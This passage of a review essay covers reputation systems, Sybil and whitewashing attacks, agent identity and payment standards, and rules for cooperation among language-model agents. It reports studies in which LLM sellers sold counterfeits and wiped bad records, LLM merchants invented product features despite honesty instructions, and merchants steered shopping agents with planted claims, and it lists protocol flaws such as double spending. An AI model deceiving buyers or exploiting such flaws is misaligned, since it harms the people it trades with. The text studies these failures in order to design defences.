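When several accounts have the same rating, a buyer picks one at random, so a seller with nine accounts competing against an honest rival with one gets the order 90 per cent of the time. Delivery records cannot expose this form of Sybil attack, because the sellers with many accounts delivered everything they sold.

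Kerr and Cohen did not fine-tune any of the strategies, and a cheat that used several at once did not need to know which trust model the buyers had. But two-thirds of the sellers in their market were dishonest and new accounts were free, which made cheating easier. The simulation shows that these models can fail badly, but not how much cheats would earn in a market where fewer sellers cheated or new accounts cost money.

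### Reputation and warrants among language models

Lei and colleagues tested whether language-model agents would exploit the same five weaknesses without being told to. In their simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4o ran both sides. The researchers instructed the sellers to maximise profit and the buyers to maximise value for money.

In each round, a seller decided how many good and poor products to make and how to advertise them. A good product cost 4 to make, sold for 8 and was worth 12 to a buyer. A poor one cost 2, sold for 3 and was worth 4. A seller could also advertise a poor product as good and charge 8 for it. Lei and colleagues call such a product a counterfeit. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and gave a thumbs up or down. From a certain round onward, sellers could also clear their record and start again.

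In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to a product by staking 8 on a claim that it was good. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim and received the seller's 8 if it was false.

| One sale | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Good product sold as good | +4 | +4 |
| Poor product sold as poor | +1 | +1 |
| Counterfeit | +6 | −4 |
| Counterfeit with a warrant, successfully challenged | −2 | +3 |

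Without a warrant, a counterfeit earns the seller 6, while an honest good product earns 4. With a warrant, the seller also stakes 8, so a successful challenge turns the gain of 6 into a loss. If buyers challenge a share q of warranted counterfeits, each counterfeit earns 6 − 8q on average, which is less than the honest 4 when q is above 25 per cent. Buyers have a good reason to challenge, since they pay 1 to win 8.

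The 25 per cent figure compares one sale with another. A seller had 18 to spend on production each round, enough for nine counterfeits or four good products. Nine counterfeits earn 54 if unchallenged, compared with 16 for four good products. Over a whole round, honesty therefore earns more only if buyers challenge more than about 53 per cent of false claims, assuming that the stakes don't use up the production budget.

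Lei and colleagues measured the sellers' intentions in the market without warrants by interviewing each seller every round and keeping the interviews out of the seller's memory. Each question described an opportunity and offered a choice between exploiting it and behaving well. The table shows how often sellers chose to exploit it, averaged over five runs.

| Opportunity | Sellers that chose to exploit it |
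|---|---|
| Sell poor products in the last round | 100% |
| Clear a bad record and re-enter | 63.4% |
| Sell poor products before buyers have any information | 43.4% |
| Cut prices to gain a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Cheat while ratings are delayed | 16.2% |

These answers are weak evidence of what the sellers would do. The question about the last round was hypothetical, and the one about re-entry was worded as if every seller had many bad reviews for fraud. Another was about cutting prices, which sellers couldn't do because the market fixed all prices. But sellers did clear their records an average of 10.6 times per run, and about 26 per cent of the products they listed in these runs were counterfeits.

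Lei and colleagues then compared the markets with and without warrants, again over five runs each. The figures are averages per run.

| | Reputation only | Reputation and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Good products sold as good | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Poor products sold as poor | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Counterfeits sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

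Warrants cut counterfeits from 13 per cent of sales to 3 per cent and nearly doubled the buyers' gain. Most of the increase in buyers' gain came from sellers making more good products, which were worth an extra 594 to buyers, while the fall in counterfeits saved them only 127. Sellers used 92 per cent of their production budgets when warrants were available, compared with about 64 per cent without them.

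The reported profits also imply that no seller lost a stake on a counterfeit, because each counterfeit earned its seller the full 6. Either the sellers attached no warrants to their counterfeits or the buyers didn't challenge them. Since the sellers paid no penalties, the improvement must have come from how they responded to the new rules.

In theory, buyers should refuse any supposedly good product without a warrant. Honest sellers would then always attach one, since it costs them nothing, and nobody would buy counterfeits. In this market, however, buyers had far more money than they needed to buy all the goods, and every product sold. A bad rating therefore never lost a seller a sale, and a seller that cared only about profit should have sold only counterfeits from the first round. GPT-4o was much more honest than that. The experiment shows little about how well ratings deter cheating when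 buyers have to choose between sellers.

Lei and colleagues also posted messages to the sellers about financial pressure. After a message about rising platform fees, sellers sold no counterfeits per run with warrants available and 7.4 without. After one about an urgent loan payment, they sold 1.0 with warrants and 9.6 without. Warrants made little difference after a message that competitors had cut their prices by 18 to 25 per cent, when sellers sold 8.0 counterfeits with them and 9.8 without.

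Lei and colleagues argue that a price war makes honesty less attractive by squeezing profit margins. But if the price of a good product fell from 8 to 6, profit would fall by 2 for both an honest sale (from 4 to 2) and a counterfeit (from 6 to 4). A stake of 8 would therefore still make honesty the better choice if buyers challenged a quarter of false claims. Prices in the simulation never changed, so the message must have affected how the model reasoned about its situation, or the result may be chance, since the number of counterfeits varied greatly between runs.

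Cheating also varied with the set-up. Under reputation alone, sellers listed about 132 counterfeits per run when the set-up included interviews, 46 in the comparison with warrants, and fewer than 10 when they could message each other, even though those messages included news of financial pressure. These differences are as large as the effect of warrants. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may be quicker to exploit a weakness, as the GPT-5.1 sellers in Erlei and Meub's markets seemed to be.

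### When honest sellers fear looking bad

A warrant penalises only claims that a buyer can show to be false, whereas a bad reputation can also harm an honest seller whose work happens to look like cheating. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models an honest expert whose efforts to avoid a bad reputation destroy all the benefit of trade.

The expert is a car mechanic. Each customer's car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one replaces every engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic did, but not which ones the cars needed.

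Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) set out the argument in four steps in *When is Reputation Bad?*. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the right repair is worth 4 to the customer and the wrong one −6, and an honest mechanic values the outcome the same way. A bad mechanic does the right repair half the time, so a visit to one is worth −1 on average. A customer should go unless the mechanic has more than an 80 per cent chance of being bad.

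Suppose customers start out believing there is a 10 per cent chance that a mechanic is bad. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After five replacements in a row, the chance is 78 per cent, and customers still come. A sixth would raise it to 88 per cent, and customers would stop coming.

Now suppose an honest mechanic has replaced five engines in a row, all of which needed replacing, and the sixth car needs a new engine too. Replacing it earns the mechanic 4 but drives away all future customers. A tune-up is the wrong repair and costs the mechanic 6, but it proves that the mechanic isn't the bad kind, which never does tune-ups. If the mechanic expects at least three more customers at 4 each, giving this one the wrong repair pays better.

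The sixth customer can foresee this. Whatever the car needs, an honest mechanic will do a tune-up and a bad one will replace the engine, so the visit is worth −1 either way. The customer stays away, so five replacements are already enough to end the business. The honest mechanic then has the same reason to avoid a fifth replacement, and then a fourth. The same reasoning applies back to the first customer, much as in Selten's argument. For a very patient mechanic, the profit from the whole business shrinks towards zero.

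Here an honest mechanic has a reason to behave badly because there is a small chance that a mechanic is bad, whereas in Kreps and Wilson's model a small chance that a seller is honest leads opportunists to behave well. Ely and colleagues attribute the difference to two conditions. First, customers can stay away, and they then learn nothing more about the mechanic. Second, any conduct that would attract customers can be mistaken for a sign of a bad mechanic. Letting later customers see whether the repairs worked doesn't solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate. The collapse doesn't occur if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic would do the right repair regardless of the effect on its reputation.

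A shorter public record doesn't help either. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory* (Sperisen, 2018) studies a version in which customers see only recent repairs. The mechanic still has a reason to do the wrong repair if customers can see far enough back to learn something useful, and a record shorter than that never changes anyone's decision.

Ely and Välimäki found that the loss can be avoided when customers also have long-term interests, for example because they keep returning to the same mechanic. This may not be enough when the adviser is incompetent. *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) models a recommender that may lack the expertise a consumer needs. In this model, an incompetent recommender's concern for its reputation never benefits the consumer, and a strong enough concern can stop all trade between them, even when the consumer has long-term interests.

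## What if a cheat can come back under a new name?

A bad record restrains a cheat only if the cheat has to keep it. In many open systems, an agent can drop an identity with a bad record and return under a new one. This is called whitewashing, and the language-model sellers in Lei and colleagues' market often did it. A single party can also run many identities at once. Both tricks work because software can take a new name with almost no effort or money.

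### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation remains when players can freely change names. In their model, members of a large population play the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs each round. Two players that cooperate get 1 each, and two that defect get 0. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, some players leave and the same number arrive. Everyone can look up the history of every name, but a new name may belong to a real newcomer or to an existing player that has just changed names.

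If names are permanent, players can risk cooperating with strangers. They cooperate with everyone, except that they defect for one round against anyone who broke this rule in the previous round. This stops working if players can change names freely, because a player can defect, take a new name and be treated as a stranger again.

In theory, the players could make changing names useless to a cheat by threatening to defect forever after a single defection by anyone. But one malicious player, or one mistake, would then end all cooperation. Under a milder version, players treat newcomers badly only after a round in which somebody defected. This hardly helps in a large population. If 1,000 players each make a mistake 1 per cent of the time, only about one round in 23,000 is free of mistakes.

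The arrangement that does survive mistakes makes newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with established players, who sometimes defect against it. Otherwise, players in good standing cooperate with each other.

Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round, so the average stay is ten rounds. Defecting gains a player 1. If the player then returns under a new name, it will probably meet an established player, and if that player defects, it gets −1 instead of 1. It also loses the chance to gain by defecting against newcomers. For these losses to cancel the gain, established players have to defect against newcomers about 58 per cent of the time.

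An honest newcomer pays the same dues. It loses about 1.05 on average in its first round and later recovers half of that by collecting dues from others, for a net loss of about 0.53 out of the 10 it could have earned with permanent names. A visitor that stays for only one round recovers nothing and earns slightly less than zero on average, so it would do better to stay away.

Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than letting established players take something from newcomers. Established players must earn enough more than newcomers that nobody wants to start again under a new name. Taking from newcomers wastes the least in creating this gap, because the established players' gain offsets part of the newcomers' loss. Making newcomers start with small deals wastes more, since nobody receives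 what the newcomers give up.

Online traders already imposed dues on newcomers when Friedman and Resnick wrote. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer at once. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the person without a reputation had to send their card first.

### What it costs a cheat to start again

In the market for reports, an established seller earns 1 by delivering and 6 by stealing the payment, so cheating once gains it 5. Suppose a new seller is paid only 4 for each of its first few reports, which cost 5 each to make. It loses 1 on each report instead of earning 1, so its dues are 2 per report. It must also deliver these reports before being paid, because otherwise it could keep the 4 and change names again.

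The table compares a cheat that pays the dues, steals one full payment and starts again with an honest newcomer that stays.

| Discounted reports required | Cheat's average profit per order | Orders before an honest newcomer breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 6 |

An established honest seller earns 1 per order, so three discounted reports are enough to make cheating the worse choice. They also keep out any honest seller that expects only five orders.

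The dues must match the gain from the largest theft that a good record makes possible. If an established seller can take an order priced at 60 with an honest profit of 10, it earns 50 more by stealing, and it would take 25 discounted reports to cancel that gain. The same problem arises if a seller can collect many payments before the first complaint.

### One party with many names

Dues discourage whitewashing, but they don't help a buyer work out whether fifty witnesses are fifty separate parties. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, named the attack in which one party poses as many, and argued that strangers on a network can't convincingly prove they are distinct unless a central authority vouches for them.

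Without such an authority, an agent can check that two identities belong to different parties only by setting them a task that one party couldn't do alone. It might ask each of them to solve a hard computing puzzle within a few seconds. But a party with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest agent can pass as 100 agents. The agent must also test all the identities at the same moment, because otherwise one machine can pass the test for any number of identities in turn. Agents in an open system arrive at different times, so simultaneous tests are hardly practical.

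Letting accepted agents vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an agent accepts any identity that ten accepted identities vouch for. An attacker that gets ten identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. If 100 honest agents run their tests at different times, even an attacker with one weak machine can show a different identity to each group of ten, so that each identity has ten agents to vouch for it.

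*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers that mention the problem. About half either recommended certification by a trusted authority or offered no solution.

### Scores that extra names cannot raise

A market that can't stop an attacker from creating names might still use a reputation score that extra names don't improve. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, model ratings as a network, with a link from each agent to every agent it rates. They call a score symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, not on which agents the links connect. They show that no symmetric score can resist Sybil attacks, except trivial ones that rate everybody equally.

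Suppose a cheat wants to look as good as the best seller in the market. It creates a fake copy of every other agent, including that seller and its satisfied customers, and copies every rating between them. The fake market connects to the real one only through the cheat. The two halves have exactly the same pattern of ratings, so a symmetric score must give the fake best seller as high a score as the real one.

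A buyer can stop a cheat from raising its score with fake identities by measuring trust outward from itself, or from another agent it knows to be real. Suppose a buyer trusts A up to 5 and B up to 3, and A trusts the cheat up to 2 and B up to 1. The buyer scores each seller by the most trust that can flow to it along these links, like water through pipes of different widths. The cheat scores 3. If it creates 1,000 identities that all trust each other up to a million, none of them can score more than 3, because any trust that reaches them from the buyer must still pass through the links from A and B to the cheat.

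A fixed starting point doesn't by itself stop a cheat from gaining trust through fake identities. EigenTrust starts from pre-trusted peers, but the colluder X in the four-peer example still more than doubles its share of trust by adding Y and trading votes with it. The flow method avoids this because trust that circulates among fake identities doesn't increase the capacity of the links leading to them.

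The flow method still has a gap because each of the 1,000 identities can separately score 3. A buyer that lost 3 to one of them should therefore use up the links that led to it before dealing with another. The scores also differ from buyer to buyer, so a market can't publish one rating for everybody. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman describes such personalisation as necessary for resisting Sybil attacks. An honest newcomer that nobody has rated scores zero with every buyer.

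### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

| Remedy | Cost to an honest newcomer | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | The fee, however short its stay | None, if it can pay anonymously |
| Deposit | The use of the money, and the risk of losing it unfairly | Someone must examine disputed deals |
| One identity per party | Very little | An issuer must check who the party is |
| Vouching | It needs a member who will vouch for it | Others can see who knows whom |

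With an entry fee, newcomers pay their dues in money. A fee of 6 per account would cancel the gain from a theft of 6, but an honest seller would need six orders to earn it back. Fees work badly when some members are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a unit of money matters only a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee must be about 111 to deter a wealthy player from defecting. A poor player can expect to gain at most 10 from its stay, so it never joins.

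A deposit is gentler because an honest seller gets it back. But someone has to decide when a seller forfeits it, and Friedman and Resnick note that people on the Internet often distrust central authorities. Whoever decides also has to distinguish theft from bad luck. If a seller forfeits a deposit of 6 for every failed order, an honest seller that fails 5 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.3 per order, almost a third of its profit.

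Friedman and Resnick prefer to make identities scarce. They propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which an issuer gives each person only once for a particular market or forum. Anyone may still use an ordinary name, but others will treat it with suspicion. Honest newcomers who use the identifier can expect a welcome from the start, because no one can get a second one to escape a bad record.

The issuer doesn't need to know which identifier belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, a blind signature, with an envelope and carbon paper. A user writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real signature. The issuer checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the outside too. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter, which the user takes out and shows to other members. Encryption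 can do the same with digital keys.

The issuer can still guess who owns a new identifier if it appears right after someone requests one. An identifier that covers more kinds of activity holds a cheat to account in more places, but it also links more of an honest user's activities. Someone who sells both children's toys and sex toys, for example, may want a separate name for each. The limit fails if people lend their real identities to a cheat. For software agents, the issuer would have to count owners, since one owner can run thousands of copies of the same program.

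### Proving who issued an agent

Agent networks in late 2026 have tools to prove who issued an agent, and standards bodies are working on ways to prove whom it acts for, but neither proof shows that the agent will behave well.

In the Agent2Agent protocol, each agent publishes an agent card, which lists its address, its abilities and how other programs should log in. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, explains that a client reads this card before it has any reason to trust the agent. Someone who altered the card could redirect the client's requests to another machine or advertise abilities the agent doesn't have.

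A digital signature on the card guards against this. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation sets out the steps. The publisher puts the card in a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same text, and then signs it. The client fetches the publisher's public key and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the card since it was signed.

Signing a card and checking its signature are both optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* says a client needs a policy on whose signatures to accept, as well as a way to verify them. Without the policy, it would accept a false card that a cheat had signed with its own key. Signed cards don't stop whitewashing either, because a cheat can make a new key whenever it likes.

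Several proposals would give agents fuller identities. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes the Know Your Agent Operating System, a framework that extends the foundation's open identity standards to many agent protocols. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes agent cards with selective disclosure, which let an agent reveal some of the facts an issuer has signed and hide the rest. An agent could prove that a licensed company runs it without revealing other details about the company. This protects privacy, but it limits whitewashing only if the issuer also restricts how many cards one owner can get.

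### Proving whom an agent acts for

A seller that receives an order from a shopping agent needs to know whether a real customer authorised it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles this with three signed records called mandates. The user or the user's agent signs an intent mandate stating the goal, such as buying a certain pair of running shoes. The merchant signs a cart mandate for the goods the agent picked, and the user's wallet signs a payment mandate for that cart. Everyone involved can then check that the purchase was authorised and that nobody altered it.

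Mandates can also carry constraints, such as a price range or a list of permitted payees, but these protect the user only if a developer fills them in. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases made without the user present sets such constraints, while the sample agent for purchases the user confirms leaves them empty.

On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, announced that it would develop standards for agents that act on people's behalf. One working group covers how people delegate tasks to agents and how services recognise an agent with valid permission. Another is writing specifications for payments, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. According to Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 standardises how people define and communicate their consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence that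 they gave it.

These standards are unfinished. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), published in September, the Alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, said work remained on secure ways for users to authorise agents, set limits and withdraw permission, and for merchants to verify that authority. The biometrics company iProov has proposed a narrower protocol. McConvey (2026), in *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, reports that it would link one specific action by an agent to a provider's statement that a human was present and approved it.

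### Flaws in the payment protocols

An agent with a valid identity can still do things that nobody authorised if the system around it fails to check. Louck (2026) reported many such failures in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, a July study from Ariel University in Israel. Louck examined three systems that let agents find and pay for services, and counted 33 flaws: 11 in CoralOS, 8 in Fetch.ai's uAgents and 14 in version 0.2.0 of AP2. One of the CoralOS flaws combines three others.

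Louck calls these flaws structural because they lie in the software around the language model, so a better model wouldn't remove them. In the largest group, with 13 flaws, the system has some means of authentication but doesn't enforce what each party may do. In another nine, the system checks a payment and carries it out as separate steps, which can let two simultaneous requests spend the same money. The rest include directories that accept descriptions without verifying them, payment addresses taken from untrusted sources, and secrets that appear where outsiders might read them.

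The evidence is stronger for the CoralOS flaws than for those in AP2. Louck demonstrated most of the CoralOS flaws on running systems, but established nearly all of the AP2 flaws by analysing sample code. Three of the AP2 flaws are absent from the version written in another programming language, and three come from gaps in the specification itself. The paper reports that structural attacks always succeed, but the attack using simultaneous payments does so only when the attacker times the requests exactly. Without exact timing, it produced double spending in 30 to 57 per cent of trials in a test with two server processes. The results assume the systems' default settings, and an operator could add protections such as a list of approved payees.

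Many of the flaws have conventional remedies. Louck built a filter that sits between agents and commercial services, checks signatures and permissions, and handles each payment as a single step. It blocked the tested attacks in four of the five structural groups and stopped none of 10,000 legitimate requests. It could only warn about exposed secrets. Some of its protection depends on the platforms' operators arranging for directories to sign their responses.

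### Why a valid signature doesn't show good behaviour

Even a payment system without these flaws would not show that an agent had made a good decision. Louck and colleagues found that a merchant could lead a shopping agent to choose a more expensive item by adding one factual claim about stock or a product's lineage to a listing. This worked in 73 per cent of trials on one of Google's models. The signatures were all valid, and the cart matched the merchant's listing.

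Payment mandates also deal mainly with the buyer's side, by helping a merchant confirm that a customer authorised an order and by limiting what an agent can spend. But in the market for reports, the cheat is the seller, which can still steal an authorised payment. The signatures would help the buyer prove who took the money, which matters if the buyer can demand a refund or report the seller.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding research on this wider problem through its Scaling Trust programme, which aims to let agents coordinate, negotiate and verify one another securely on people's behalf. The programme does not yet offer a standard that markets can adopt.

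A market could attach ratings to an agent's verified owner instead of to the agent. An owner who cheated would keep the bad record after launching a new agent, and fifty agents with the same owner would count as one witness. Honest owners could no longer keep unrelated dealings separate, unless the market gave each owner a single identifier that nobody could trace to them, as Friedman and Resnick proposed.

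## Which rules keep cooperation going when some agents cheat?

Knowing who owns an agent and how it has behaved helps a buyer choose a partner, but the partner may still earn more by cheating. The rules of a market can change that. Researchers have compared four kinds of rule. Under repetition, the same agents keep meeting. Under reputation, new partners can see an agent's past conduct. Contracts make payments depend on what each agent does. Mediation lets agents hand a decision or an exchange to a third party, the mediator, so that neither side can defect.

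The swap of reports is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and we can use it to illustrate each rule. Each agent gains 5 if both deliver and nothing if both withhold. If only one delivers, the agent that delivers loses 5 and the other gains 10.

### How each rule makes delivery pay

If the same agents keep swapping, each can make its next delivery depend on what the other has done. Under the grim trigger strategy, an agent delivers until somebody withholds, then withholds forever. Let δ be the chance that another round follows. If both agents always deliver, each expects a total of 5 / (1 − δ). An agent that withholds gets 10 once and nothing afterwards, so delivering is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. Cooperation unravels if the agents know which round is the last, as it did in Selten's chain-store story.

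Under the grim trigger, one accidental defection ends cooperation permanently. If each of the two agents defects by mistake 1 per cent of the time, this happens after about 50 rounds on average. Tit-for-tat, a gentler strategy, starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. It did particularly well in computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

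Reputation extends the threat of punishment to agents that change partners every round, but the agents need a norm for who deserves punishment. Under one such norm, called standing, every agent starts in good standing and loses it by refusing to cooperate with a partner in good standing. Refusing to cooperate with a partner in bad standing is allowed. To apply this norm, an agent must know whom its partner refused to cooperate with, because otherwise it can't distinguish a cheat from an agent that punished one.

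A mediator can make cooperation worthwhile even when agents meet only once. Suppose it announces that it will deliver for both agents if both delegate to it, but withhold on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The table shows an agent's own payoff.

| | Partner delegates | Partner delivers directly | Partner withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent delegates** | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent delivers directly** | −5 | 5 | −5 |
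| **Agent withholds** | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Delegating is never worse than the other choices, and it is the best one if the partner delegates too.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both agents agree that whoever withholds pays the other 6. If the partner delivers, withholding then earns 4, less than the 5 from delivering. If the partner withholds, delivering earns 1 and withholding earns 0. Delivering is better either way, as it would be with any payment above 5. A warrant works similarly, except that only the seller puts up money.

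*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the one-off game, each of the four rules can sustain the better outcome in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation requires the full history. The proof uses a grim trigger for every rule, so agents follow the cooperative plan and return to the worse equilibrium if anyone departs from it. Choosing a mediator or contract other than the planned one counts as a departure.

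The theorem shows that cooperation can last but doesn't guarantee that it will start, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four rules. An agent that expects its partner to reject every contract gains nothing by accepting one, and an agent that expects its partner to withhold in every round loses 5 by delivering. Promises alone don't help, because withholding still has a higher payoff whatever the agents promise.

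### Six language models under the same rules

Tewolde and colleagues then tested whether language models would reach these cooperative equilibria. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They instructed each model to maximise its own points, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

The models played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust game in which both players choose at once. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the public goods game, three players can each contribute 1 to a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally, so a contributor gets back only 0.5 of the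 1 it put in.

Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and agents saw up to three past rounds. One version of reputation showed only a partner's recent games. A fuller version also showed the games of that partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' partners. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, a vote selected one, and each agent then decided whether to use it.

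The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates.

| Rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Trust game | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
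| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

With no rule, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Contracts beat mediation overall, almost entirely because of the public goods game, the only one with three players. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still chose partly at random, to "stay unpredictable". If a mediator contributes only when everybody delegates, one player who doesn't delegate stops it from contributing for the other two.

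Contracts could also favor some agents over others. In the public goods game, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 under contracts, more than the 1.5 each agent would have received if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected. These averages are uncertain, but they show that an enforceable agreement can be bad for some of the agents who accept it.

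Average payoffs across six equally common models may not last, because owners tend to switch to agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated 1,000 steps in which models with higher payoffs became more common. With no rule, GPT-4o died out because the others exploited it, and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With the rules, the average rose to 0.99 under repetition and to 1.00 under mediation and contracts, because models that failed to cooperate missed out on the gains and became rarer. The researchers could not run this test for reputation.

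However, selection acted only on these six models, none of which was designed to cheat. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work.

### Why fuller histories didn't help

The fuller record produced lower payoffs in all four games, although in theory it should have helped agents tell cheats from agents that had punished cheats. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the extra information became clutter. With a contract, an agent can see the new payoffs, and with a mediator, its main decision is whether to delegate. With a history, it has to work out what its partner is likely to do. Under reputation, 58 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players, far more than under any other rule. *The Memory Curse* (2026) also links greater recall to a weaker intention to cooperate in language-model agents.

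The design of the test may matter as much as the amount of information. The agents had no shared norm for interpreting the histories, and three rounds are too few to work out every agent's standing. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the fuller record scored higher than the simpler one with two rounds of history (0.54 versus 0.49), but lower with three (0.36 versus 0.41) and four (0.41 versus 0.42).

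The agents also couldn't refuse a partner, so they could punish a cheater only by defecting, which made their own records look worse. An agent that can refuse can punish a cheater without making its own record look worse.

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built RepuNet, a system in which each agent writes a short assessment of its partner after an encounter, with a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep a link to that partner. The agent can also gossip about the partner to others, who may then cut their own links to it.

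The researchers tested RepuNet with 20 agents run by GPT-4o mini, some inclined to help the group and others to help themselves. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving scheme, and made investments that a partner could misuse. The table shows the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
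|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| No gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Agents with good reputations formed clusters and left defectors isolated. Gossip added little, perhaps because it rarely warned agents about defectors. In the energy-saving test, about 90 per cent of it was positive. Agents had a network of links in every version, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from cutting links. It does show that agents used links poorly without assessments to guide them. RepuNet also has each agent assess its own reputation, which may encourage good behaviour by itself. The tests included no agents that deliberately spread false gossip.

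### Penalties based on complaints

A platform that wants to penalise cheats often can't tell who cheated. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model merchants that write their own product listings. Under competitive pressure, the merchants invented features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings, even when instructed to be honest. The platform saw only complaints, and satisfied buyers had made some of them by mistake.

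After each round, the platform reduced a merchant's reputation by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the complaint rate, r is the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The tolerance τ, about 0.075 in the tests, allows for the mistaken complaints that honest merchants receive, so a complaint rate of 7 per cent brings no penalty. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty heavier for merchants with good reputations, because buyers check their claims less and so complain less about the same lie. At a complaint rate of 20 per cent, the penalty for a merchant with a perfect reputation is 4.6 times the penalty for one with a reputation of zero.

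Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule. They kept 96 per cent under Jøsang and Ismail's beta system and 89 per cent when the researchers removed the tolerance. A platform can estimate τ from the merchants with the fewest complaints, as long as honest merchants are the largest group. It has to assume a value for λ, since it can't tell from complaints how many misled buyers stayed silent.

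The penalty protected buyers by moving sales away from merchants with low ratings, but by itself it barely changed how much the merchants lied. They lied less only when they also received a short note after their score fell, reminding them to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what they had done. The note didn't mention honesty, and a generic note sent at the same moments had no effect.

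When merchants could remember the lesson, the share of invented claims among the features they added fell by about 0.6 for the two models that had lied most, and by 0.17 and 0.34 for the other two. Explaining the penalty in every round worked less well. The merchants talked about correcting themselves but kept lying about half the time. Equilibrium arguments depend on agents responding to incentives, but these agents often needed a prompt to connect their falling sales with their conduct. In an open system, a platform can't rewrite a merchant's instructions, but it could send such a prompt with the new rating.

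### A market that fills up with cheats

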